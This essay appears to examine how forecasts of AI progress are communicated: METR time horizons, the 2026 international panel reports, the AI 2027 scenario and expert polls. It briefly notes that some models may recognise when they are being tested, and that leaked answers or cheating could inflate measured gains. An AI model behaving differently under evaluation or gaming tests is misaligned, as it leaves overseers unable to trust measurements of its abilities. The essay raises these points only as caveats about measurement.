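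Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust, as many communicators fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020 and including one on the BBC News website, they presented figures with a numerical range, a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower, or no mention of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

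That result is a good reason to print ranges, though the experiments concerned facts such as unemployment and migration rather than forecasts. A forecast with a range from 2030 to beyond 2100 might reduce trust more. People can also trust a number without understanding its range, so the result doesn't show that ranges would help them make better decisions.

### What the international panels wrote

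Two large groups of scientists assessed AI for governments in 2026, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led or co-led both. The first group published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report describes one kind of progress in usefully concrete terms: AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase in a year, so the length of task doubled about every seven and a half months, or faster.

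The length of task an AI system can do "reliably" depends heavily on the success rate the word stands for. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about 4.9 hours, roughly ten times the half-hour figure for a higher success rate. A newspaper could correctly report either figure for the AI systems of that period, provided that it gave the success rate.

The report's executive summary is less informative about the future, calling it "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. This avoids false precision, but a reader can't tell whether a plateau has a 5% or a 50% chance, and almost any result would be consistent with the statement. The summary could have been more specific, since the report gives probabilities elsewhere, including the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% for a tripling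 of the pace.

The second group is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region of the world. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* appeared in July 2026. The executive summary cites a study of "certain software tasks", in which the length of the tasks that the best systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. According to the summary, if that continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

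This statement is more careful than most public ones because it specifies the kind of task and makes the forecast conditional. But it omits the success rate, and readers could mistake "four to seven months" for a margin of error when the range more probably covers different periods. A chart later in the document gives doubling times of 6.6 months for the earlier record and 4.6 months since October 2024.

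"Soon" is hard to interpret without a success rate, because the sentence could reasonably refer to either a 50% or an 80% horizon. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, so at the panel's doubling times it would reach a 40-hour week in about five to nine months. The model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, which would take 13 to 23 months to reach 40 hours.

The panel also describes the pace of progress with varying confidence. It calls AI capabilities "potentially accelerating" in the chapter on AI science, but writes in the introduction that "empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities". It cites METR's time-horizon paper for the second claim, and that paper's main finding was that time horizons, measured in hours, grow exponentially. Whether this means capability is accelerating depends on the scale used, so "potentially" was the better choice.

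A similar problem affects the United Nations panel's claim that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them. There is good evidence that measurement is weak, since tests saturate, models memorise answers, and some models may recognise when someone is testing them. But weak measurement also makes it harder to be confident about how fast capabilities are advancing. The panel lists seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs and productivity, but omits the future pace of AI progress. It predicts "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term without giving a date or a probability.

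In the press release, United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. That would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in a million or one in two. Readers can easily mistake this statement about the evidence for one about likelihood. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, urged leaders to act "without delay", and the headline of UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) sounded more settled than a preliminary report with a list of evidence gaps can support. Governments may have good reason to act before the science is settled, but that is a different argument from saying that it is settled.

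Newspaper coverage left out some of the panel's more careful wording. A Reuters summary in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, repeated the claim that AI is outpacing scientific understanding but omitted the doubling time, the kind of task and the condition, so readers couldn't tell what had been measured.

### A scenario that people read as a date

*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a detailed story month by month, and its title contains a year. The team regarded 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for the events it describes, but many readers took the title to mean that the events would probably happen by that year. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and other members of the team had later dates.

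The most likely year and the median can be several years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of some kind of AI:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

In this forecast, the most likely year for the event is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 76% chance that the event won't happen by the end of 2027. "Our most likely year is 2027" and "it probably won't happen by the end of 2027" are both accurate summaries.

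In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, and that his forecast was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. That was about two years later than his earlier median but three years later than the date in the title, so a reader who went by the title might have concluded that the forecast had already failed. A table of probabilities beside the title could have prevented much of this confusion.

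Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A concrete story is a reasonable way to show how separate forecasts fit together and give critics something specific to dispute, but it is a poor way to tell the public when something will happen.

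### METR's chart in the news

Far more people saw METR's chart than read about its methods. Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* called METR the informal umpire of AI and compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The chart also helped prompt figures such as Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders to advocate slowing AI development, before such calls became front-page news in summer 2026.

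A time horizon is a statistical estimate, whereas researchers can measure transistors and carbon dioxide directly. METR's estimate for a model can change even though the model hasn't, as happened when METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected its calculations in March. If an article gives a horizon without the version or date of the estimate, its figure may soon differ from the one on METR's website.

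METR has tried to correct how people use the chart by warning about its precision, its relevance to whole jobs and its reliability above 16 hours, but those warnings are much less memorable than the chart's steep line.

A newspaper could convey much of the missing information by printing success rates for several task lengths. Under METR's formula, fitted to the 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, the model has about a 91% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task, 81% at a one-hour task and 56% at an eight-hour task. Readers would get quite a different impression if the same estimate were reported as "It can do 12-hour tasks". Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with plots of success rate by task length, especially as new tests include longer tasks.

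### Probabilities, scenarios or task results

Company leaders often give the public a date and little else. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI will be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, only 22.3% of researchers thought that AGI existed, even though the definition required only the level of a well-trained person.

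Such misses can discredit people who never made the forecast, because the public may remember that "the experts" were wrong. Forecasts can also miss by being too late. Gizmodo reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Vaguer wording protects forecasters from embarrassment but tells the public little. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations aimed largely at EU policymakers, suggests that transformative effects "could emerge within years rather than decades". Someone who thinks this has a 5% chance of happening and someone who thinks it has a 90% chance could both agree with that statement.

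Forecasting groups publish explicit probabilities. The best argument for this is that others can check them. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance and only 40% of them happen, she is overconfident, whereas nobody can disprove a forecast that something "could" happen. The main objection is that a number may look much better supported than it is, and forecasts for the 2040s won't be checkable for a long time. People also tend to turn probabilities into a yes or a no. Gizmodo reported in a headline that the average expert disagrees with the technology companies, based on a 23% figure for rapid progress. That figure was a forecast of how a panel would vote. Even if it were the probability of rapid progress, 23% would be high for changes as drastic as those in the rapid scenario.

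Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend using AGI forecasts as scenarios to plan for. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also object that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a government judge whether a particular policy would change that chance.

The objection is strong for policies meant to prevent an event, but weaker for preparations that limit the damage. Suppose emergency plans cost $10 million and would save $200 million if AI progress suddenly tripled in speed. They are worth the cost if the chance of that happening is above 5%. Both the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% exceed that, so a government could act without settling who is right. If the plans would save only $80 million, the threshold would be 12.5%, and they would be worth the cost by the experts' estimate but not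 by the superforecasters'. Planners can't prepare for every plausible scenario, so they need at least rough probabilities to choose among them. The reception of *AI 2027* also shows how easily the public can mistake a scenario for a forecast.

Sarma and colleagues propose that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans, which works with either approach. Their examples are AI completing weeks-long software projects by itself, or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers need more exact definitions. An AI that succeeds once in twenty attempts can complete such a project, but an agency preparing for widespread use might want to wait until it succeeds sixteen times in twenty. "Half of AI research" could mean half the hours, half the tasks or half the value.

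People who doubt that any general scale of capability makes sense would prefer to report only concrete results. Saying that a model completed 53 of 60 specified repairs, with the same tools as last year's model, requires no theory of intelligence, and readers can judge whether those repairs resemble their own work. But someone still has to choose which result to publish, and that choice can mislead as much as an index. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending largely on the harness. Task results also describe past performance, while a government deciding how to train teachers or build power stations has to assume something about the next ten years.

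Concrete results are the best way to tell the public what AI can do now, and probabilities are most useful for events that people can check within a few years. Probabilities for longer periods rest on little evidence, so scenarios with defined triggers are a better basis for public planning than a single date.

Officials may use uncertainty as an excuse to wait, whatever format a forecast takes. Both international panels describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt policies that don't work, while those that wait for clear evidence may act too late. A list of caveats at the end of a forecast can make waiting seem cautious, even though AI may also progress faster than expected, as it did at the Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters can reduce this risk by saying which decisions depend on the date. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that investment in innovation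 should continue whatever the timeline, that workforce policy can respond to observed changes in the labour market, and that safety measures should follow what AI systems become able to do.

### Rewriting one claim

METR estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks doubled every 131 days, or about four months, among models released since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. "AI ability doubles every four months" is easy to remember, but it presents a result about software tasks as a law about AI in general.

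Forecasters should also say what would overturn a claim about the rate. Doubling every 131 days means growing about sevenfold in a year, and doubling every 161 days means growing about fivefold. Growth of less than fourfold in a year would mean a doubling time longer than six months, clearly outside METR's range. Two models wouldn't establish this, because each model's estimate is so uncertain. Testers would need several models and tasks long enough for the best model to fail.

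A newspaper could print this:

> On tests published in January 2026 by the research group METR, the length of programming task that the best AI systems finish about half the time has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The doubling time could be anywhere from three and a half to just over five months. The result covers mainly software work, and the pace may not last. If the length grows less than fourfold over the next year, this estimate no longer holds.

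If there is room only for a headline, "AI completes longer coding tasks" is safer than one with a doubling time, because it gives only the direction of the trend and names the kind of work.

A legislator needs to know how strong the evidence is and what to do if it changes:

> On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tests, which consist mainly of software tasks, the length of task that leading AI models complete with 50% probability doubled about every 131 days among models released since 2023 (95% interval: 107 to 161 days), and every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Confidence is high that newer models can complete longer tasks of this kind. Confidence is only medium that the doubling time was between three and seven months, because most of the evidence comes from one organisation's tests, and low that the same pace applies to other work or will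 continue until 2028. The task length also depends on the reliability required. For a leading model from February 2026, it was about 12 hours at 50% success, but only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The four-month estimate should be withdrawn if growth over the next year is less than fourfold on comparable tests, or if leaked answers or cheating explain much of the measured gain. Plans for AI that can work unsupervised should be reviewed when independent testers find that a model completes 40-hour tasks at least 80% of the time.

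The confidence levels are judgements, and another group of experts might rate the second one low. The 40-hour trigger is only an example. An agency worried about cyberattacks might choose a much lower success rate, because attackers can keep trying until an attack works.
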